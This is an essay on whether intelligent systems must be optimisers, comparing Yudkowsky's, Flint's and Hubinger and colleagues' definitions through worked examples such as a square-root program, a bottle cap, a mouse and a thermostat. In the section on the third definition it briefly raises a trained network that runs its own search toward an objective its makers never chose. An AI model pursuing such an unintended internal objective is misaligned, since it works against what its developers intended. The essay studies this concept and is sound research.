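# Must intelligent systems be optimisers? The optimiser concept tested on ten kinds of system

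## What it means to call a system an optimiser

In computer science, an optimisation algorithm is a program that finds, exactly or nearly, the input at which a function has its highest or lowest value. Engineers use "optimisation" more loosely, for any work that makes a process or product better suited to its purpose. Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason, use "optimiser" more broadly still, for a system that pushes outcomes towards a small preferred set. These outcomes may be anything from the value of one variable to the state of the world. Both a chess program and a team of builders are optimisers in this sense.

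Much of the theory also relies on the claim that anything broadly intelligent is an optimiser. If this is true, results about optimisers apply to every sufficiently capable mind, including those nobody has built yet. Otherwise, they apply only to some designs, and researchers need to find out which.

### The claim and its critics

People usually take the claim for granted, but commenters state it explicitly under *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that intelligence and motivation are essentially unrelated, so a superintelligence could have nearly any goal. One commenter described how they defend it to sceptics. They ask them to set aside the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that goes through all possible actions and mechanically picks the one that leads to the most paperclips.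 Sceptics tend to reply that such a machine would not be truly intelligent, and the commenter answers that it would still be dangerous. Someone then proposed replacing "AI" with "outcome pump", and Paul Crowley suggested "a really powerful optimization process".

Another participant complained that the new name assumed the conclusion. A third defended the name, saying they were fairly confident that all intelligences are optimisers, though not that all optimisers are intelligences, and that much of what they had wanted to say about intelligences turned out to be something they believed about optimisers. They gave the first claim as a reason for choosing the word, but didn't argue for it.

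A commenter writing as Dmytry objected that the word "optimiser" suggests a process that changes its environment to reach a result fixed in advance, and that nothing people ordinarily call intelligent fits that description. Humanity doesn't fit, since the ancient Egyptians could not have said what result it was working towards. Nor does a program that improves an aircraft wing inside a fluid simulator, because it changes only its own model. Dmytry also argued that a system can steer powerfully without being intelligent, as a thermostat does if its heater and cooler are strong enough. A more capable agent may even affect the world less. Suppose two agents run the same algorithm with the same goals, which include leaving the world as it would have been without them, but one has a faster computer. The faster agent will find plans that disturb the world less.

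Dmytry described intelligence as the capacity to choose a course of action, by some criterion, from a giant space of possible ones, which is very close to what other writers mean by optimisation. The two sides were partly using "optimisation" to mean two different things, steering the world and searching among options. Someone can therefore accept the claim that intelligent systems must be optimisers in one sense and reject it in the other.

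Wei Dai raised a more practical doubt in the same discussion. On Dai's reading, the orthogonality thesis depends on the assumption that people can build AI around a generic optimisation algorithm, one that accepts a wide range of objectives, and Dai did not think anyone could safely assume this yet. An uploaded human mind, for instance, would have roughly human motives and no separate component for setting a new objective. Whether intelligent systems are optimisers depends in good part on whether they have such a component.

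### Why the claim needs an independent sense of "intelligent"

The claim is true if we define intelligence as a kind of optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog posts are the starting point for most later discussion, defined it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" rules out a system that is good at only one thing. "Efficient" means that using more resources counts against a system, which is why Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) rates evolution as stupid by human standards, even though human engineers cannot build a butterfly. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes "all intelligences are optimisers" true by definition, like "all triangles have three sides", so we learn nothing from it about any particular person or program.

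Other definitions from AI research have the same difficulty. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) draws on Shane Legg's catalogue of 71 definitions, 18 of them from AI researchers. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, Ray Kurzweil as the optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense search space. Anyone who starts from the last definition assumes that intelligence involves search before examining any system.

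Testing the claim requires a definition of "broadly intelligent" that does not already assume that intelligent systems are, or are not, optimisers. The simplest candidate is competence across many kinds of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends a similar view, that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many different goals in many different environments and does not reduce to a single number. These goals can belong to the examiner rather than the system. An examiner can set a letter to translate, a fault to diagnose and a route to plan, and mark the results, without establishing whether the system has any aim of its own or searched for its answers. On the same view, a system can fail at something that looks trivial to people and still have outstanding general intelligence, and a high score on one type of test, such as an IQ test, does not establish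 breadth.

### Three definitions

Yudkowsky's definition is about small targets in large spaces. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and nearly every way of arranging them gives something that is not a car at all, so whoever made one hit a tiny target. To put a number on this, *Optimization* starts from a preference ordering, meaning a ranking of outcomes from worse to better with no numbers attached. Take the outcome that actually occurred, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and work out how probable it was that one of them would have come about anyway. The probabilities come from a default distribution, which describes how things would go if the supposed optimiser were absent or did nothing. Then:

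optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as preferred as the actual one)

The score is measured in bits. Suppose that eight outcomes are equally likely by default and the second best occurs. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. A score of 20 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a million. The formula ignores effort. As one reader pointed out under the post, a measure that ignores the number of trials makes exhaustive search the best algorithm. For this reason, Yudkowsky takes resources into account when he discusses intelligence.

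Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even if disturbed on the way. For example, a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint will build a house, and will rebuild any walls knocked down overnight. Flint treats the chamber and everything in it as one system, without dividing it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Billiard balls in motion lack this robustness, because moving one a few inches will probably leave them all somewhere else. Flint's criterion is robustness to disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky's is the improbability of the result. Optimisation therefore comes in degrees for Flint, depending on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how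 large they can be, and Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system.

The third definition comes from machine learning. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A planning algorithm qualifies. So does the learning algorithm that trains a neural network, because it searches through settings of the network's parameters. A bottle cap keeps water in but does not qualify, because its human designer did the searching. Being an optimiser is a property of the algorithm that a system physically runs, "and not a property of its input-output behavior". The definition is this strict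 because Hubinger and colleagues worry that a trained network might come to run its own search, guided by an objective that its makers never chose. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

### The square root of two

Flint's essay includes a program small enough to try all three definitions on. It finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly moving a guess downhill on a function that has a minimum at the answer. The function is (x² − 2)², which is zero at √2 and −√2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts at x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts one thousandth of the slope from x until the size of the slope falls below 10⁻⁸. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the second guess is 1.004. After roughly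 1,300 rounds the guess is within a billionth of √2 and the program stops.

This is Flint's model case of an optimising system. If someone interrupts the program and overwrites the current guess, it heads back to the same answer, whereas most software would give wrong output or crash. The code as printed fails for some first guesses, although Flint writes that any number will work. At zero the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns zero. Positive guesses up to about 15.8 reach √2, and their negative counterparts reach −√2. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers overflow. The program still counts as an optimising system, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge, but the size of a basin has to be calculated.

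The program also meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, at least as they apply it, since they count gradient-based learning algorithms as optimisers and this is the same procedure with one parameter. A stricter reader could object that only the slope affects what the program does next. The code computes the value of the objective on every round, but deleting that line would not change the output. The program never compares two candidates and keeps the better one. If "explicitly represented" means that the system must use a stored score, even textbook gradient descent is a borderline case.

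A score in bits depends on the choice of a preference ordering and a default. Suppose the ordering is closeness to √2. If the default is a number drawn evenly at random between 0 and 2, the final guess scores about 31 bits. If the default is instead what would have happened had the program not run, the variable would have stayed at 1, so the probability of a result at least as good is zero and the formula gives infinity. The program is the same in both cases, so a figure for optimisation power means little without a stated default.

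### Outside and inside

A second program, one line long, prints the stored number 1.41421356237. Measured against the random-number default, it scores about 38 bits, more than the gradient routine, because the stored value is more accurate. It meets neither of the other two definitions, since it runs no search and would print an altered number if someone changed the stored one. Its accuracy comes from whoever calculated the digits beforehand.

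Yudkowsky's and Flint's definitions are outside definitions, meaning that they concern what a system brings about, either in the one case that occurred or across many cases with disturbances added. The definition in terms of search is an inside definition, because it concerns how the system works. An outside definition can apply to things whose workings nobody knows, but it can also include things that hardly anyone wants to call optimisers. The risk with an inside definition is that it excludes things people do want to call optimisers. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, declines to reserve the word for internal search because that would leave out systems that steer by feedback along the one path they actually take.

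Alex Altair, who writes the wiki of the agent foundations group Dovetail, states in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and that people mostly feel they know one when they see it. According to Dovetail's *Optimization*, researchers do not agree on the intuitive notion either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as a mathematical map that takes a level of optimising power, a target function and a starting distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At zero power the distribution stays the same, more power never lowers the expected value of the target function, and as power grows without limit that expected value approaches the highest attainable. This definition is useful for proving theorems about what happens as optimisation gets stronger. It is less useful for deciding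 whether an unfamiliar device is an optimiser, because it takes the target function as given, and the difficulty is finding out whether the device has one.

Informal usage tends to be closer to Flint's account. A reply to the LessWrong question *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* called the exact boundary an open research question and said that a system is more optimiser-like the more reliably it converges on a target from different starting points and despite obstacles. It also described language models without further training as "clearly intelligent" but less optimiser-like, because a different prompt leads them to a quite different outcome. Accepting both parts of that judgement at least weakens the claim that all intelligences are optimisers.

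### Three questions to ask of any system

Because there is no agreed definition of an optimiser, it is better to ask the same questions about each system separately and see whether certain answers tend to occur together.

To judge from outside whether a system hits a small target, an observer must name the target and the default before looking at the result. Otherwise any outcome would count as a hit, because the observer can draw a very small target around it afterwards.

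Evidence that a system searches internally among options must come from its mechanism. The system must generate candidates and choose among them using an objective represented somewhere inside it. Good results are not enough to show this, as the example of the stored square root demonstrates.

Yudkowsky also tests whether calling a system an optimiser predicts anything that a plainer description does not. The label is useful if telling someone what the system wants, and how powerful it is, lets them describe its future behaviour in a shorter message overall. Otherwise, according to *Measuring Optimization Power*, there is "no predictive benefit". For example, saying that a coin wants to land heads predicts nothing beyond saying that it always lands heads. The label is useful for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because an opponent can predict that it will win far more easily than they can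 predict its moves.

The test matters because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, any object, even a brick, maximises the objective "1 if it does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise". When a reader of *Optimization* objected that almost any behaviour might count as optimising some preference, Yudkowsky replied that the supposed preferences have to yield predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. A high score in bits is not enough by itself either, because, as another reader observed, if every plausible optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits is evidence that no optimiser was at work.

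The square-root program does fairly well on this third question. If someone overwrites the guess at an unknown moment with an unknown number between 1 and 10, we can't predict the next steps but can still predict the final value. Yudkowsky singles out this kind of situation as the one where talk of optimisation beats a mechanical account. Still, we can predict just as much from "the procedure has a stable resting point at √2", which doesn't mention preferences. The answer therefore depends on the rival description and also on who is describing the system. Yudkowsky grants that a powerful enough mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and would not need to attribute aims to people. Attributing aims is still useful for observers who cannot do that.

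## Bottle caps, balls in valleys and a mouse in a maze

Simple objects are good tests for definitions of an optimiser because everyone knows how they work. If a definition counts a bottle cap as an optimiser, the definition is probably wrong. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used the bottle cap, an example that came largely from Abram Demski, to challenge a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimises for a goal if the world meets that goal much better than it would if the system did not exist or did something random.

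### The cap, the liver and the Go player

A screwed-on cap passes this test easily. Without it, the water would evaporate or spill. Suppose that an open bottle has one chance in 1,024 of keeping its water through a week in a rucksack. The cap then has 10 bits of optimisation power. But the cap is only a rigid object, and its designer did all the optimising.

Filan did not find this example decisive, because Yudkowsky also requires the label to help with prediction. "A rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap than one that refers to its aims, so Yudkowsky can exclude it. Filan was uneasy about this reply, because a program that pursues its aim badly, in ways that anyone can predict from its source code, should surely still count as an optimiser.

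His second example is a liver, which is too complicated for any short physical description. Without a working liver a person would die and stop earning, so the liver makes their bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do to raise the balance much further. Yet it seems wrong to say that a liver optimises for money. Filan later added that a liver may well be an optimiser of something, since it keeps the body's chemistry steady. He objects that, under the test, it counts as an optimiser of the wrong thing.

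One reader suggested that the test might detect things "downstream" of an optimiser, since real optimisers produced both objects. Filan replied that natural selection would then count as downstream of something that optimises for hotels, because it has greatly raised the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader proposed looking at which effects happen only through other effects. The liver affects the bank balance only through health, so health is the better candidate for its goal. This seems right, but the same reasoning can be repeated until the liver's goal is the exact list of its physical effects, and any object, such as a brick, achieves a goal of that kind.

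The test also fails in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a thought experiment from debates about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, he is playing Go fairly well by imagining the results of various moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays terribly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the test implies that he is not optimising to win. If Shin would win 99 times in 100, a win by Filan scores only about 0.015 bits, however much he searches.

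Someone replied that this result is correct for that goal. A player who cared only that their side won ought to let Shin play, so Filan must have some other goal, such as winning unaided. The same person saw that this reply is weak because Filan doesn't know Shin is there. They imagined Alice, who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. An observer who looked only at results would conclude that Alice's goal is to destroy paintings. To get her goal right, the observer has to work out what she believes. The observer could instead average over all the worlds in which Alice might have received the same evidence, but would then have to decide how probable each world is, and an agent whose starting assumptions differed from the observer's would look foolish.

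### Flint's verdicts

Under Flint's definition, a system is an optimising system if the whole system returns to a small target after a disturbance, so the definition does not depend on removing anything. According to *The ground of optimization*, a capped bottle is not an optimising system. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is as large as the basin of attraction, and a water molecule placed outside does not tend to go back in.

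One reader objected that Flint had reached this answer by drawing the basin around the water already in the bottle. If the bottle is in a sealed room and the basin includes every position in the room, the target is much smaller than the basin. The bottle with an ordinary cap is still not an optimising system, because stray molecules do not return. But if the cap let molecules in and never out, stray molecules would bounce around the room until they hit the cap, and eventually all of them would be in the bottle. The verdict on the ordinary cap therefore depends on how the water behaves, as it should, but the definition also counts a bottle with a passive one-way valve as an optimising system.

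Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system. It tolerates changes in the ball's position and speed but not in its shape, since a cube would not roll. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck behind it, but a competent robot lifts it over. In Flint's terms, the robot gives the system more *robustness*.

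Flipping a single bit in the robot's memory can disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Flint uses two further measures to compare such systems. *Duality* is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part that it optimises. This is easy for the robot and the ball, but not for the ball and the valley or for a growing tree. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, but no comparably small change would redirect a ball rolling on its own.

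Retargetability is probably the most useful of these measures for deciding whether intelligent systems must be optimisers. It corresponds closely to Wei Dai's question about whether a mind has a separate component that holds its objective. Duality is a poorer guide, because the optimising part may not be the one that fails when damaged. A well-built AI might survive the loss of a server and still be the part that optimises everything else.

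Flint excludes a satellite in orbit as well as the moving billiard balls, but for a different reason. A nudge puts it into a slightly different orbit, without any chaos, and it has no tendency to go back. (The essay later gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. This must be a slip, since an ideal orbit does not draw nearby orbits towards it.)

The reader who imagined the one-way cap pointed out that both verdicts depend on what counts as the target and what counts as a disturbance. On a billiard table without friction, nearly every ball would eventually drop into a pocket and stay there, so an observer could treat friction as a disturbance that keeps the balls from their target. A satellite in low orbit loses speed to the thin air and tends to end up as wreckage on the ground. If it has thrusters to correct its course, its orbit becomes the target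 and the drag becomes the disturbance.

Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimiser. A person earning money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is a part that system needs. Asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This avoids Filan's absurd conclusion, but the same reasoning rejects the question for the things people most want to classify, such as a program on somebody's server, because they are also parts of larger systems. A commenter suggested that parts could be classified by the tasks they solve, where an object solves a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimising system for that task. The commenter admitted that accounting software would then qualify, because an accountant who has it reliably arrives at correct accounts.

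A system can also be an optimising system in Flint's sense without being an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system can return to a stable state after disturbances without anything inside it that anticipates the future. A review posted under Flint's essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball in a valley can't do this, and nor can a spreading infection, though both move reliably in one direction. Calling the ball an optimiser adds nothing to what gravity already predicts, but *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, accepts that simple systems of this kind are optimisers, if boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class.

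### One-step solvers and the counting of states

Flint's definition requires a system that moves through time and could go off course, but some optimisation does not work like this. To minimise x² − 6x + 10, a program can differentiate the function, set the slope 2x − 6 to zero and solve for x = 3. This is an optimisation algorithm in the textbook sense, but it does not start with a guess and improve it step by step, so it has no path to disturb.

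One could answer that the computer still passes through a series of physical states, starting with the answer blank and ending with a 3 in memory. But this path is not robust, because the program will not correct the error if someone overwrites the 3 or changes the 6 halfway through the calculation. It can find the right answer for each new function, but coping with varied inputs is different from recovering after a disturbance. The solver does not fit the internal-search definition either, because it never compares candidates.

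The size of a target also depends on how an observer counts states. If a program repeatedly sets an 8-bit variable to zero, the target is one value out of 256. With a 64-bit variable, the target is one out of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, although the program is no more capable. Anyone can pad the description of a system with extra variables that return to zero at every step, which enlarges the basin as much as they like and leaves the target the same size. The commenter who raised this problem suggested using the simplest description, but observers may disagree about which one is simplest.

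The same thing happens with a metal bar that is hot at one end. Left alone, its temperature evens out. Cutting a piece off the bar doesn't prevent this, though similar damage would stop most computers. If a state is a pattern of temperatures along the bar, an even temperature is one pattern among a vast number, and the bar reaches it from almost any other. If a state is instead a complete arrangement of the bar's atoms and their energies, nearly all arrangements have an almost even temperature, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. Flint uses the second definition to conclude that the universe, which is running down towards disorder, is at best an extremely weak optimising system, whereas the first definition would make it a very strong one.

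### The default distribution

Yudkowsky's measure needs a default distribution, though not a path. Most of the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post about whether optimisation can be measured on a universal scale, as information can, is about which default to choose. One commenter imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first earns a far higher score.

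The commenter also observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the default treats all possible states of the world as equally likely, the score does not reflect this difference. A default that fits the surroundings does better. If a taco would have turned up anyway with probability 1/4 in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, the scores are 2 bits and about 20 bits. But whoever sets those probabilities must already know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what the score was supposed to measure. For this commenter, finding the right default is "the entire problem".

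Even with a sensible default, tasks with equal scores can differ greatly in difficulty. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction, where the solver is given x and z and must find y such that x + y = z, with a logic puzzle, where the solver must find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. We can set up both tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success, say one in 2¹⁰⁰, and a correct answer to either then earns 100 bits. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, but no known method quickly solves the puzzle for every formula.

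A defender of Yudkowsky's measure replied to such complaints that it measures how surprised someone would be to find the world so far up the preference ordering if they believed no optimisation process was present. Garrett Baker objected that a person who knew everything would never be surprised, so nothing would be an optimiser for them. Whether something is an atom, by contrast, does not depend on how much anyone knows about it.

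Another participant answered Baker with the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would have stayed untidy with probability 2,047/2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits. The uncertainty is about the room without the robot, so learning how the robot works does not lower the score, and becoming surer that the room would have stayed untidy raises it. Anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds can instead set up the same mess twice, put the robot in only once, and compare the results.

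This answer works for the robot, but it replaces "no optimiser is present" with "this object is absent", and Filan's examples show that these are different. If we remove the bottle's cap, the water is lost, so the cap is credited with bits of optimisation. But someone who believes only that no optimisers are present can still expect bottles to have caps, and would not be surprised that the water stayed in. If we remove Filan from the Go game, Shin takes his seat, so Filan gets almost no credit for the win. Someone who believes that no optimiser is present must leave out Shin as well, and would be astonished to see a series of good moves.

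The version based on surprise therefore gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the observer has already decided that Go players are optimisers and bottle caps are not. The experimental version doesn't depend on that decision, but it gets both cases wrong. The same choice would arise for versions of the measure that use utilities instead of a ranking.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

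Another approach is to measure how much attributing goals to a system helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this is useful for predicting what it does. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

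In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right. A utility function represents the goal by assigning a number to each outcome, in this case +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

It would be too strict to predict that a mouse with this goal always turns towards the cheese, because one mistake would refute the hypothesis completely. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider a family of hypothetical mice, one for every possible level of success. Each behaves as randomly as it can while achieving its own level, hence "maximum entropy". With a single decision, the probability that a hypothetical mouse makes a given move is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that move). At β = 0 the mouse moves at random. As β rises it goes to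 the cheese more and more reliably, and when β is negative it tends to avoid the cheese. The score comes from whichever hypothetical mouse predicts the real one best:

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(actual move) − log₂(1/number of possible moves)]

Suppose that the real mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor is the hypothetical mouse that does the same, for which β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability that it gives to the real mouse's moves is

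0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.722

whereas for a random guess the figure is −1. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and so report it as 0.19. A hypothetical mouse with a 90% success rate would have given an improvement of only 0.214 bits, and one that never missed would have predicted infinitely badly, because it gives the actual mistakes a probability of zero.

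A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. Yudkowsky's formula, with random movement as the default, would give the random mouse half a bit on average, since it gets the cheese, and so 1 bit, half the time. A mouse that always turns left also scores 0 for cheese, although its behaviour is predictable. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as a perfect cheese-seeker, because the score reflects how unlikely its success or failure is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign to scores for doing worse than chance.

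Doubling all the utilities does not affect the score, because halving β cancels the change. The highest possible score is the sum of log₂(number of options) over all decisions, so two left-or-right decisions allow up to 2 bits. A longer task gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

A bottle cap scores zero on this measure if we describe it as having only one option, because log₂ 1 = 0. The liver is a harder case, because assuming that it works to raise its owner's bank balance lets us predict that it will keep the owner alive, which is much better than predicting random behaviour. Assuming that it promotes health presumably gives even better predictions. When MacDermott and colleagues do not know the goal, they search a class of utility functions for the one that predicts best, which would favour health over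 money. The result depends on which utility functions are in the class. If one of them rewards being on the left, the mouse that always turns left scores 1 bit.

Alice and her button remain a problem. She always presses it and so always destroys paintings. She scores 1 bit for the goal of creating paintings, but only because she always does the opposite. With the minus sign, she would seem to be working against paintings. The calculation uses the button's true effects, but Alice is mistaken about them.

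### No cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, change the mouse example in several ways to argue against this kind of measurement. If there is no cheese, all strategies are equally good, and the measure cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score possible here, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This reply is weak, since a score of 0 only means that the behaviour is no evidence of the goal. But their example does show that the measure cannot separate having a goal from having a chance to achieve it, since a hungry mouse still wants cheese after someone takes it away.

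They also replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, and accept that the same theorem may deal with it. Next they replace the cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it turns. They argue that the answer here depends on what we mean by affecting the outcome. But the definition gives 0 even without the theorem, because if both moves have the same utility, the most random mouse that achieves it moves at random, which is no better than the baseline. They are right, though, that somebody has to decide whether the two outcomes are the same. If the modeller considered it better to fall in from the left, the score could be positive.

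The exact goal is harder to identify. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In the small grid, these goals all predict the same moves and so receive the same score. An experimenter could learn more by replacing the cheese with cream cheese, or by offering cheese that the mouse can only eat later, but there would always be finer distinctions left to test.

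In the last variation, two mice can smell the cheese and watch each other. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. When one walks away from the cheese, the other must work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that reasoning. The causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use describe a single agent whose surroundings do not reason about it. Methods for several agents exist, but according to Rajcic and Søgaard the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

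They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure", and that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. They would keep such scores but want the assumptions stated openly, and they recommend simulations with many agents as a way to study how goal-directed behaviour arises. Their conclusion goes a little too far. Once someone has fixed the options, the candidate goal and the causal diagram, anyone who does the calculation for the 80% mouse will get 0.278 bits. Only the choices made before the calculation depend on the observer, as with the default distribution and the counting of states.

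### Agency as a mechanical fact

Filan takes nearly the opposite view. He regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, partly for practical reasons. Someone who trains a controller for a machine may not realise that the controller itself runs an optimiser, so Filan would like to be able to detect this by inspecting the algorithm before anyone runs it. A definition based on prediction does not help, because a person who has the source code can compute the behaviour directly and gains nothing by attributing a goal. On that definition, the system would stop counting as an optimiser as soon as they inspected its code.

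A commenter disagreed with Filan, arguing that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who see human qualities in things. The commenter compared bubbles in boiling water to bacteria, since they also grow, split, merge and die, and said bubbles seem less alive to us only because we understand the physics. Filan replied that he can understand, down to the physical level, a machine running UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, and UCB still seems to him to be an optimisation algorithm. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives a related reason to look at mechanisms. If people infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the criterion for agency, and they cannot tell an agent from a good imitation.

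Rajcic and Søgaard also object to this approach. Very different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit of cheese, so there may be no common feature to find. A goal also isn't always fully inside the system. A mouse might represent only "something yellow" and still be heading for the cheese.

They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Another classifier, trained to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Filan. The "goals" were two ways of sorting artificial data points, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that their choice of classifier may explain the result. Failing to read a goal from raw weights also does not show that nobody can recognise optimisation in a mechanism. Anyone who reads the program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent can see that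 it repeatedly moves its guess downhill.

A bigger problem for Filan is that he offers no definition. He wrote about bottle caps partly to encourage someone to find a definition based on a system's internal workings, but he knew of nobody who had done so when he later reviewed the essay. Hubinger and colleagues' definition in terms of search is the nearest candidate, but it excludes the one-step solver, whose workings can be fully inspected.

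## Thermostats, guided missiles and trees

A thermostat is as easy to inspect as a bottle cap, but unlike a cap it responds to its surroundings. It measures the temperature, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, which engineers call feedback control. Many far more capable systems also use feedback control, and the simplest ones show what a system can do without searching among options.

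### A feedback loop

Suppose a thermostat has a set point of 20 °C and takes a reading every ten minutes. It turns the boiler on if the reading is below 20 °C and off otherwise. The outdoor temperature is 0 °C. Every ten minutes, the room cools by 5% of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the boiler, if it is on, adds 2 °C.

When the thermostat reads 19 °C, the error is 1 degree, so the boiler comes on. Over the next ten minutes the room loses 0.95 degrees and gains 2, so it reaches 20.05. The boiler goes off and the room drops to 19.05. If nothing else happens, the temperature keeps swinging between about 19 and 20.5.

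Suppose someone opens a window just after a reading of 20.05 °C, and the heat loss triples. The boiler is off, so the room falls to 17.0 before the thermostat takes another reading. The boiler then comes on, but the room keeps cooling, and the next two readings are 16.5 and 16.0. After half an hour the person shuts the window. The readings rise to 17.2, 18.4, 19.4 and 20.5, so the room recovers within 40 minutes. If the window had stayed open, the room would have settled at 13.3 °C even with the boiler running constantly.

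The thermostat stores one number and follows one rule. It has no information about the window, the weather or the strength of the boiler, and it can correct an error only after the error has occurred. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive. A cow's brain has a loop of this kind, which makes the muscles and liver produce more heat if the blood cools, but the loop is only a reserve. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body reacts in advance, so the blood gets warmer without cooling first.

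### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* separates two processes that people call optimisation. In selection, a process constructs a candidate, evaluates it and then tries another. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that might test many settings for a neural network before it outputs one. Trying a bad setting uses only computing time and doesn't make any other setting worse. In control, a system can't experiment like this. A heat-seeking missile follows only one path, getting partial feedback from its sensors as it flies, and each turn affects which turns are still possible.

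Demski gives a series of increasingly agent-like examples. A bottle cap has neither sensors nor actuators, while a thermostat has both. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat and achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, but no identifiable part of it represents its target. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, though it probably steers by formulas rather than by search (Demski is not sure about real missiles). A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a game counts, but it chooses its moves by searching.

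The guided missile is an awkward case for Hubinger and colleagues. It represents an objective, has a model and calculates how to reach the objective, but they don't count it as an optimiser because it does no internal search. Demski thinks that systems start to seem like agents somewhere before the chess program, and that a powerful controller could do serious harm without any search. But it would not do that harm by planning a betrayal in advance.

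### Paths not taken

An observer can measure how well a selection process has done by comparing its output with a randomly chosen candidate, since the options and their scores are both available. A controller takes only one path, so its target is small only in comparison with the other paths it could have taken, and someone has to decide which paths those are.
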